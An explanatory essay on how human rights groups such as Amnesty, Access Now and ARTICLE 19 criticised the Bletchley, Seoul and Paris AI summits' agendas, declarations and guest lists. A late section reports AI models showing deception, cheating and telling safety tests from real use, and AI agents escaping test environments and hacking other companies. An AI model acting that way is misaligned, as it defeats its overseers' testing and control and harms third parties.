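# Human rights organisations and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

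## The summits, the organisations and what they asked for

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Each ended with a joint declaration of governments' intentions that was not legally binding. Human rights organisations, including Access Now, Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19, pressed governments to base the summits on international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. They objected to the agenda, the guest lists and the declarations. The dispute continued at a fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

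### The three summits

The British government called the first meeting to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Three of the five objectives in the UK Government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mention frontier AI, and the other two concern safety research and the good uses of safe AI. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, 28 countries and the European Union signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. The focus on frontier AI brought existential risk (the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe) into high-level diplomacy, and it was the first thing the human rights groups objected to.

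South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit together, partly online, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The summit produced two main texts with different signatories, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, with an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. The next day ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the countries on the ministers' list, while the leaders' list includes no African or Latin American country.

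France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS beforehand that safety would be only one of five topics. Sources differ slightly on how many parties endorsed the final statement. Hamrakura's *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach* (2025), a news report from two days after the summit, gives 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, and notes that the United States and the United Kingdom declined. HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from a think tank in The Hague, gives 60 states, probably because it counted the two unions as states. Late signatures may also have affected the counts. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, by a Paraguayan digital rights group, reports that Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica and Panama signed a day after the others.

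| Summit | Date | Host | Stated theme | Outcome document | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks and safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (ministers) | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
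| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |

None of these texts covers military uses of AI. A note at the top of the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Paris summit did produce a separate declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons.

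### The organisations

Amnesty International was the most active of the groups. Its *Advocacy Briefing for Defending the Rights of Refugees, Asylum Seekers, and Migrants* (2025) describes it as a movement of more than 10 million people, funded mostly by members and individual donors. Before Bletchley, it signed an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Computer Weekly reported that Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Before Paris, Amnesty's French branch helped to launch an appeal from about a hundred organisations, published in Le Monde as *AI as developed is fuelling a global exploitation system* (2025). After New Delhi, Amnesty complained in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that praise for India's technological progress had obscured the harm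 AI systems do there.

Access Now is an international organisation that defends human rights online and runs RightsCon, a regular conference on technology and rights. In *AI Action Summit*, it called the Paris meeting a missed opportunity but credited the French government with convening it. ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, it published *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, which called on the British government to halt and roll back its own mass surveillance systems. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) argued that the Paris summit paid lip service to rights and leaned towards deregulation.

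EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations that works mainly on European Union law. Its part in the three summits is hard to trace, and it does not appear to have issued a statement on them under its own name. The Open Rights Group, one of its British members, was more visible.

Human Rights Watch has studied AI in welfare, policing, migration and employment, but it appears to have published nothing on the Bletchley Declaration, either Seoul text or the main Paris statement, so it cannot be counted among their critics. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, does list the separate Paris declaration on weapons among several initiatives on military AI. The briefing objects that these initiatives discuss "responsibility" only in the abstract, and that this imprecision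 risks erasing obligations states already have under international law. Other groups made a similar objection to the civil texts, but Human Rights Watch did not extend its own to them.

### Three strengths of rights language

Governments readily mention human rights in texts about AI. Much of the disagreement over the summit texts is about what effect this wording has. Rights language, meaning wording on human rights in a summit text, has roughly three levels of strength. The examples that follow are invented.

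The weakest texts name human rights only as a value, as in "We share a vision of AI that reflects human dignity, human rights and innovation." No government could breach that sentence, because it doesn't require or prohibit any act.

A firmer text names international human rights law as binding on states: "States must comply with their obligations under international human rights law whenever they buy, build or use AI." This creates no new obligations, since the treaties already bind the states that ratified them, but a government that endorsed the sentence could hardly argue later that AI falls outside those treaties. The reference also brings in decades of rulings on privacy or discrimination. The sentence does not specify what the right to privacy requires when police use a particular camera.

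The strongest wording sets a specific duty, such as "Each government will forbid its police to use facial recognition on crowds", so an outsider can check whether the government did what it promised. A duty might also concern human rights due diligence, a continuing process by which a company or public body finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights, or remedy, a way for a person whose rights were violated to have the wrong recognised and put right.

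The groups wanted specific duties set out in law, which neither summit declarations nor treaties had given them. A ban in a summit declaration would still be a political promise without legal force, while a treaty may bind its parties to something quite vague.

### The demands

Human rights organisations were making these demands five years before governments began to hold AI summits. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) traces the demands to 2018, when an earlier boom in machine learning led to a series of voluntary "AI ethics guidelines". Access Now and others responded at that year's RightsCon with the Toronto Declaration, which called for respect for equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems. They considered the guidelines too weak and wanted enforceable law grounded in human rights.

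The organisations' first demand is for binding rules. Amnesty International argues that there are already many non-binding codes and guidelines, and that they often fail to protect people. The case for binding rules is strongest for companies, because states already have legal duties under the treaties they ratified, while companies' responsibility for people's rights rests mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law. Many of the largest AI developers have said they will uphold the principles, and Access Now wants them to carry out the due diligence the principles require. A statute could make that responsibility a legal duty with penalties.

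The groups also want the rules to cover state agencies that use coercive powers. In a statement for the opening of the Paris summit, Amnesty International (2025) said that regulation must have no loopholes, and that law enforcement, border management and national security bodies must meet human rights standards from research and testing onwards. These agencies can detain or deport people, and governments are often keenest to exempt them.

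Some uses of AI, in the groups' view, no safeguard can repair. Here they part company with the risk-based approach that the leaders endorsed in Seoul, under which the precautions grow with the risk. Amnesty International accepts precautions for many systems but holds that a technology incompatible with human rights law by design must be banned. Its list for the Council of Europe's treaty, in Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), ran as follows:

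- facial recognition in public places;
- social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or circumstances;
- predictive policing, which forecasts crime or offenders from data;
- sorting people into categories by their biometric data;
- emotion recognition;
- risk assessment and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers.

The UN General Assembly had warned by consensus that certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. Access Now asked the UN to specify those uses, suggested biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and called for concrete steps to prohibit them.

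The groups ask that people already harmed by an AI system first get an explanation and then a remedy. Amnesty International treats information about AI-supported decisions as a precondition of redress, because people cannot contest a result if they do not know that an algorithm flagged their file. Its usual example is the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a discriminatory system to look for fraud in applications for child benefits. Amnesty International UK said in its response to Bletchley, *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, that the people affected were still waiting for justice.

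Access Now's last demand was that human rights defenders, civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business) and legal bodies be included in negotiations on AI governance from the outset, not as a "tick the box" afterthought. It named the coming Paris summit as one place where this should happen.

A two-day meeting cannot legislate, as the groups knew, so no summit could have met the demands on this list. Amnesty International UK asked that commitments made at Bletchley bring governments closer to regulation centred on human rights, and progress towards such regulation is a fairer test of the summits. In December 2026, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) told the British prime minister that the government was still failing to deliver it, and that the government's reply to a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights was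 more than two weeks overdue.

### The treaty alternative

One agreement from this period has the binding legal form that the groups wanted. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the convention, once in force, places legal obligations on the states that ratify it.

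The convention is not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. The United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement five months later. Canada and Japan signed the convention on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit.

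The groups welcomed the idea of the treaty but disliked much of its content. In April 2024, with the draft nearly final, Amnesty International objected to its blanket exemptions for national security and national defence, and to its broad exclusion of research and development. Amnesty wanted states instead to justify each exception separately, by showing that the measure has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. It also complained that the draft let each state decide whether to ban anything.

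The draft's treatment of companies was also disputed. It let each state choose between applying the convention's obligations to private actors and taking "other appropriate measures", and Amnesty warned that this could leave out the businesses that do most of the world's AI development. The final treaty kept this choice, and states have used it differently, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures. The EU will rely on its own AI Act, which Access Now faults for failing to ban the most dangerous uses and for exempting police and migration authorities from transparency requirements.

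Access Now was blunter about the finished treaty, saying that its exceptions and those of the AI Act "make a mockery" of claims to rights-based governance. Its sharpest example was Israel, which signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature while, in Access Now's account, Israeli forces were using AI targeting systems in Gaza. Israel has not ratified the treaty, so it is not yet bound by it. Even if Israel ratifies, the exemption for national defence would keep those systems outside the treaty.

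## The objection to the focus on frontier AI

The British government built the Bletchley summit around the most capable AI models and the disasters they might one day cause. Human rights organisations replied that much simpler systems were already violating people's rights, and that a summit about remote catastrophes would make this harder to put right. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

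1. AI systems now in use violate people's rights.
2. Governments have limited attention and regulatory effort to give to AI.
3. Talk of a remote catastrophe uses up that attention and effort.
4. The companies that build AI gain from this, because regulators leave their existing products alone.

No single group argued for every step. They documented the violations at length, but mostly took it for granted that attention is scarce.

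### How the groups argued

The open letter to Rishi Sunak of 30 October 2023 had more than 100 signatories, including Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and Access Now. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, published it. The signatories wanted the prime minister to consider people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, and people living under biometric surveillance or predictive policing. They called the summit "overly focused" on speculation about frontier systems, and said the corporations building those systems were now trying to shape the rules.

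In the week before the summit, Sunak promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithms, responded through Amnesty International UK on 1 November that such tools were often discriminatory, and that an earlier British trial had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. Satija thought the summit's agenda clearly favoured the tech industry.

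ARTICLE 19 demanded that the government start with its own surveillance, and based its case on policing. The policing minister was pressing forces in England and Wales to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images for a suspect's face, and to use live cameras more widely. Meanwhile, the government's biometrics commissioner was warning that the police had still not deleted millions of images of innocent people, more than a decade after being told to.

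The claim about scarce attention is most explicit in Access Now's 2024 essay, where the organisation complained that fear-mongering was draining "regulatory energy and focus" while real violations went ignored. It partly blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that has paid for much of the advocacy on AI catastrophe. Access Now considers the movement's approach radically utilitarian and at odds with human rights. The worry is presumably that if policy simply adds up expected harm, a small chance of extinction can outweigh any number of wrongly accused families, whereas a right is supposed to protect each family regardless of the total. Access Now also thought the diversion suited companies that would rather avoid strong regulation, and that the "understandable desire" to share out AI's benefits drew further attention away from the harms.

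An appeal that Le Monde published before the Paris summit in February 2025 called potential existential risks "a distraction". It listed present harms instead, such as an Austrian employment service's algorithm that would not direct women towards IT jobs. Access Now, EDRi and the French and Italian branches of Amnesty signed the appeal, but ARTICLE 19 did not.

These texts share a vocabulary but differ in how firmly they reject concern about future risks. The open letter is moderate. Its signatories plainly doubted the "remote" risks, but they argued that dealing with present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", which implies that there are future risks to manage. Access Now's essay is much stronger, dismissing "science fiction risks that will never materialize". The moderate view would accept a summit that gave proper time to both subjects, while the strong view implies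 that any time spent on existential risk is wasted. The Le Monde appeal falls between the two, conceding that the risks are possible but giving them no place in policy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The systems the groups had in mind are often quite crude. Amnesty's usual example, a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013, is also well documented. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructed the model from an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, government and parliamentary papers, and records of debates. Amnesty also put its findings to the Dutch government.

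The model's developers compared correct past applications with those that officials had classed as inaccurate, and derived several dozen risk factors for inaccuracy, each worth one or more points. A new application's risk score was the total points for the factors it met. A self-learning component let the model change how it worked without anyone reprogramming it. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but could not see why the score was high.

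One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". If two families' applications differ only in citizenship, the non-Dutch family gets a higher score, and if the score is high enough the authorities stop its payments and investigate. The Dutch government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied, seemingly correctly, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike.

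Officials could reclaim all the childcare benefits a family had received over a missing signature, and the bill easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If they had labelled someone a fraudster and that person owed more than €3,000, they presumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Poorer families often owed more, because the state had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs, compared with a third for families on high incomes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after admitting that people with foreign or dual nationality were more likely to be investigated. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

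Amnesty blames the model for only part of the scandal. Harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings did much of the damage, and some of the discrimination did not involve the risk model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, for example, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The case still supports the claim that AI systems already violate rights, but it does not support the claim about distraction. The model dates from 2013 and the scandal broke in 2018, years before any summit discussed existential risk, so talk of extinction can hardly explain why Dutch ministers were slow to act.

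The Netherlands is not the only example. Fortune (2024) reported on an Amnesty study of four of the 60 algorithms that Denmark's benefits agency used to look for fraud. Amnesty concluded that the system risked discriminating against the people it was meant to protect. The Danish authorities disputed parts of the findings, according to a note to GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation for other journalists. In July 2025 Amnesty International UK published similar criticism of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. A minister told Parliament that month that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in decisions to refuse a payment (Western, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*). The Dutch experience suggests that human judgement is a weak safeguard by itself, because a civil servant also reviewed the high-scoring cases there, but without knowing the reasons for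 the scores.

### The government's defence

The UK Government answered this objection before the summit opened, in an introduction to the event titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It said the summit would focus on misuse, for example in cyber or biological attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It argued that governments urgently needed to discuss these risks together because models were improving so quickly and unpredictably. It accepted that AI could also discriminate and misinform, but thought that existing forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, could handle these problems better. For domestic policy, it pointed to its white paper on AI regulation.

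This is a reasonable division of labour. A country can repair its own benefits system without an international summit, but it needs other countries' help to protect itself from a dangerous model that a foreign company releases. The defence depends on the other forums being effective, however, and Amnesty had a good reply on this point. Two of its staff, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, wrote in the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that Britain and the United States were trying to keep the private sector out of the Council of Europe's treaty and to add loopholes for national security. If they were right, the British government was referring its critics to a forum it was helping to weaken.

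The programme at Bletchley was somewhat broader than the critics had feared. One roundtable discussed the effects of frontier AI on society, and the summary in UK Government (2023) calls some of them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". According to the chair's statement issued by the UK Government, participants also noted that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reported that Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the emphasis on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the final declaration. Even so, the roundtable was about frontier models, so it did not cover scoring systems like the Dutch one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, had objected to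 this kind of boundary because governments that define their task by extreme risks in practice leave every existing system out of international governance.

Some researchers who took catastrophic risks seriously also wanted work on present harms to continue. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the agreement that frontier systems could do catastrophic harm. He added that attention to them "must not detract" from work on the concrete harms of systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable communities. His disagreement with the open letter is largely one of emphasis, whereas his disagreement with Access Now's essay is about whether the catastrophic risks are real or fictional.

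### Does concern about extinction displace other concerns?

Critics outside the human rights movement made the same charge of distraction. *Big bang, low bar* examines a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hardly anyone had tested the charge before *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

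The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people care less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm rose slightly. The strongest evidence for the distraction theory came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result was of borderline statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

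This is good evidence against Access Now's complaint that existential risk draws away the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, while nearer harms such as job losses raise concern. But the groups were at least as worried about ministers and regulators, and opinions measured just after reading five headlines are weak evidence of how a government plans a summit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

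For institutions, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Bletchley is the clearest case of displacement, since the organisers deliberately left most present harms to others. In the same week, however, the US government issued an executive order that covered safety tests for AI models as well as civil rights, privacy and workers' rights. Nolan and Maryam praised it in PoliticsHome for attending to present human rights concerns. Since one government addressed both subjects in one document, the amount of attention available for AI is evidently not fixed.

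*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, critically examines each premise of the distraction argument. For each supposed effect of existential-risk talk, it considers whether the talk caused the effect and whether the effect distracts anyone. It argues, for instance, that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment into AI. The paper accepts that distraction is possible where people talk only about abstract future systems and openly play down current harms, or where executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. This leaves the human rights groups with a narrower claim about particular speakers and their motives, which is easier to defend than the claim that existential-risk talk distracts people in general.

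The Paris summit offers a rough test of this objection because existential risk was no longer central there. If existential risk had been crowding out human rights, human rights groups should have gained from the change, but they were no happier. Writing in The Wire after Paris, Amnesty's senior director of research and policy complained that "doomsday narratives", mainly from industry, had dominated the British and Korean summits, and that national investment and technological sovereignty had then taken over in France. The director argued that neither discussion dealt with human rights harms. This is only one observation, and much else had changed between the summits, including the American government, but it suggests that governments' reluctance to regulate AI has causes that have little to do with extinction.

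### Frontier risk since 2025

Later evidence has weakened Access Now's prediction that the risks would "never materialize". In February 2026, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception and cheating among the new behaviours. The report also found that models were learning to distinguish a safety test from real use, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model that can do this may behave well only while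 someone is testing it. Besides catastrophic risks, the report covers jobs and the effect of AI on people's ability to make informed decisions, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

More direct evidence came that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes further details about OpenAI's agents and demands from members of Congress for urgent action. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

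None of this threatens extinction, and Access Now could fairly say that it had more sensational risks in mind. But loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks were the risks that the British government put on the Bletchley agenda, and both are now present harms, with victims, though on a small scale. Experts no longer divide neatly between the two subjects, if they ever did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and the centralisation of power and disinformation were close behind.

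The open letter's moderate claim has held up better, but only partly. Some of what the groups wanted would help with both kinds of risk. Amnesty, for example, objected to excluding research and development from the Council of Europe's treaty, and the agents escaped during internal testing, which such an exclusion leaves unregulated. Other demands would make no difference to frontier risks. A ban on facial recognition does not help contain an AI agent, and an audit of the Dutch model would not have shown anyone how to build a secure test environment. Present harms deserve attention for the sake of the people who suffer them, but fixing them is not enough to prepare for frontier risks.

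Amnesty's article in The Wire shows that the organisation still held its 2023 view after the Paris summit. The article was published before the incidents of 2026, and it is unclear whether Amnesty or any of the other groups has since changed its position on existential risk.

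## Who was invited and who was left out

The human rights groups linked the summits' agendas to their guest lists. Amnesty's David Nolan and Hajira Maryam wrote in PoliticsHome that Bletchley's focus on frontier AI was no surprise, because the British government had organised the event with little transparency and heavy influence from industry. The groups had no rules to appeal to, since the summits have no fixed membership and each host decides whom to invite. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes the whole sequence as improvised.

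### The Bletchley list

The UK Government's list of organisations attending Bletchley, last updated the day before the summit opened, has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for governments other than the host and 7 for multilateral organisations. It does not include Access Now, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, ARTICLE 19, EDRi or any trade union.

Nolan and Maryam's claim that "No human rights groups were in the room" is too strong if taken literally. The list includes the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington organisation that works on civil rights and liberties online, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems. It also includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights under civil society, but this is a weaker counterexample because the Commission is an African Union body that monitors how states apply the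 African human rights charter. The claim is true of the large international organisations that work on the whole of human rights law, which were the most likely to argue from states' treaty obligations.

The two writers also said the guests came overwhelmingly from a narrow section of the AI industry, but industry had a third of the entries on the guest list. They described the civil society contingent as mostly UK-based think tanks and academics. About half of its 46 entries are universities, academies and research institutes, but American bodies outnumber British ones by more than 20 to 13. Only six are based in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, whose peoples the groups call the global majority.

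The list counts organisations, not people or speaking time, so it may make the organisers look more inclusive than they were. Amba Kak, the director of AI Now, an American research institute critical of the big technology companies, addressed ministers and chief executives on the second day. According to AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told them she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room".

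ARTICLE 19 called the guest list "far from inclusive" and hinted that ministers had selected the guests carefully because the government was expanding police surveillance. But the list included AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had all criticised facial recognition.

### What the invited groups said

On the first day, some of these critics issued a joint statement, published as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven organisations and five individual experts signed it. They asked governments to enforce the laws that already apply to AI and to add new ones, with independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability when things go wrong, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions.

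The signatories also asked that researchers at any new AI institutes examine AI systems where people use them, and consider whether AI is the right tool at all. They wanted research that informs policy to be free of industry influence, because companies could not be allowed to "mark their own homework". Governments, they argued, should require transparency and testing without waiting for more research, since a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security already justified both.

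This statement is very close to the open letter that Amnesty, ARTICLE 19 and Access Now had signed two days earlier, including its argument that work on present harms prepares governments for future risks. The large rights organisations' main argument therefore reached Bletchley even though they were left out. One of the statement's signatories, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The statement's signatories pointed out that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

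### The organisers' reasons

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped plan the summit, explained the small guest list on X. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported his argument that Bletchley Park was small and the meeting had to stay focused, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He expected a roughly even split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The only companies attending would be those "building the most powerful models", and he presented their attendance as scrutiny.

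The final list of 120 organisations was less strict than that. Its industry entries include Sony, Salesforce, the defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models. Since the summit had room for these organisations, it could probably have included Amnesty too.

The UK Government also defended itself by pointing to its consultation. It acknowledged that places were limited and said that hundreds of people and organisations had contributed beforehand, through 24 events and online question sessions. Its partners were two national academies, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the business networks techUK and the Founders Forum, with no rights group or union among them. Participants raised discrimination, disinformation and job losses, but the published summary does not identify who made each point, so it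 is impossible to tell whether any human rights organisation took part. The summary mentions privacy and intellectual property rights but not human rights.

Velasco and colleagues offer a better argument for a small meeting. They credit the early summits with securing voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and worry that a wider agenda would draw the summits into broader social and regulatory debates. They propose one track for leading companies and countries with advanced AI to discuss how to govern the most capable models, and another for a broader group to discuss AI in the public interest. Civil society would presumably sit mainly in the broader group, away from the discussion in which companies have most at stake. The companies need to be present because nobody else can commit them to anything, but this doesn't justify leaving out their critics.

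Some people who were satisfied with Bletchley agreed that the guest list was too narrow. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, and others told Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* that they wanted trade unions and other communities to be more involved next time.

### Seoul

Kak had told the leaders at Bletchley that she hoped the group in Korea would be broader and more representative. The participants list for the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is much shorter than the Bletchley list, and academia and civil society lost the most places.

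| Entries on the official list | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |
| Governments | 27, excluding the host | 20, including both hosts |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |

Only one of the seven organisations that had signed the Bletchley communique, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is on the Seoul list. Seoul was a smaller event, which CSIS called a "mini summit". Asia Business Daily counted 22 guests from companies, academia and civil society combined at the ministers' session. Industry had slightly fewer entries than academia and civil society at Bletchley but twice as many in Seoul, a change that the smaller size of the event doesn't explain.

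The most detailed complaint came from South Korea itself. On 20 May 2024, the day before the summit, six organisations issued a statement in Korean and English. The statement, Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범* (2024), called for robust international norms to protect people's safety and human rights from AI. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, signed it with the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital rights network Jinbonet, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a committee of the group Cultural Action, and a campaign against the privatisation of healthcare.

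The six organisations welcomed the growing agreement that AI poses risks, praised the UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, and hoped that the Seoul summit would help turn abstract principles into concrete norms. But they objected to who would write those norms. South Korea's science minister had described inclusion as sharing the benefits of AI and respecting different languages and cultures. The organisations replied that developing countries and marginalised people should help govern AI as well as receive it. They wanted an open forum in which all countries could take part equally, instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

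They also accused the organisers of excluding civil society from a summit with inclusion as a theme. They said the official website did not properly explain how the meeting would work or who the stakeholders were, and that the government had not invited organisations critical of its AI policy. The English version says this "inadvertently" undermined inclusion, while the Korean version leaves out that word and says it damaged inclusion from the start. The participants list is consistent with the complaint, since the only South Korean entries outside government and business are Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university.

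The six organisations also criticised the science ministry's domestic policy as contradictory. The ministry said it wanted to prevent the abuse of deepfakes, but it defended an AI bill without penalties on the grounds that too much regulation could hold back industry. The organisations asked the new National Assembly for an effective law, and asked governments for international rules to stop companies getting around domestic ones.

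The large international groups mostly stayed out of this argument. Access Now, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, ARTICLE 19 and EDRi appear to have issued no statement on Seoul. Access Now left the summit out of its survey of AI governance later in 2024, although it did ask for a seat at the Paris summit. In February 2025, ARTICLE 19 referred to Bletchley as "the last AI Summit", overlooking Seoul. The groups gave Seoul the least attention of the three summits, perhaps because a short, partly online meeting seemed less worth the effort. Seoul also had the shortest civil society list.

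### Paris

France invited far more people. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 participants from governments, companies, research and NGOs worked in five contact groups from the summer of 2024. The French foreign ministry put the number above 800. The organisers also held five civil society meetings with more than 500 organisations and included civil society in the steering committee. An online consultation drew 11,661 participants, according to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024). The consultation's results went to the summit's working groups. The organisers expected over a thousand guests from business and civil society at the summit itself.

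This time some human rights groups were admitted. Access Now attended the main summit with some of its partners, particularly those from the EU. EDRi issued no formal statement, but it posted on social media from the event that two of its staff were there with heads of state, executives and "(some) civil society representatives". It regretted that the summit had put the needs of business before the public interest.

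The complaints in Paris were therefore mostly about who could afford to come and which parts of the summit they could enter. Amnesty International called the participation of civil society in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". It said the organisers had not prioritised funding for a proper dialogue with people from the global majority, or supported human rights advocates who needed visas. ARTICLE 19 also cited financial constraints and opaque invitations as barriers. Access Now regretted that the organisers had invited few civil society organisations, especially from the global majority, and seemed to have preferred speakers from technology companies.

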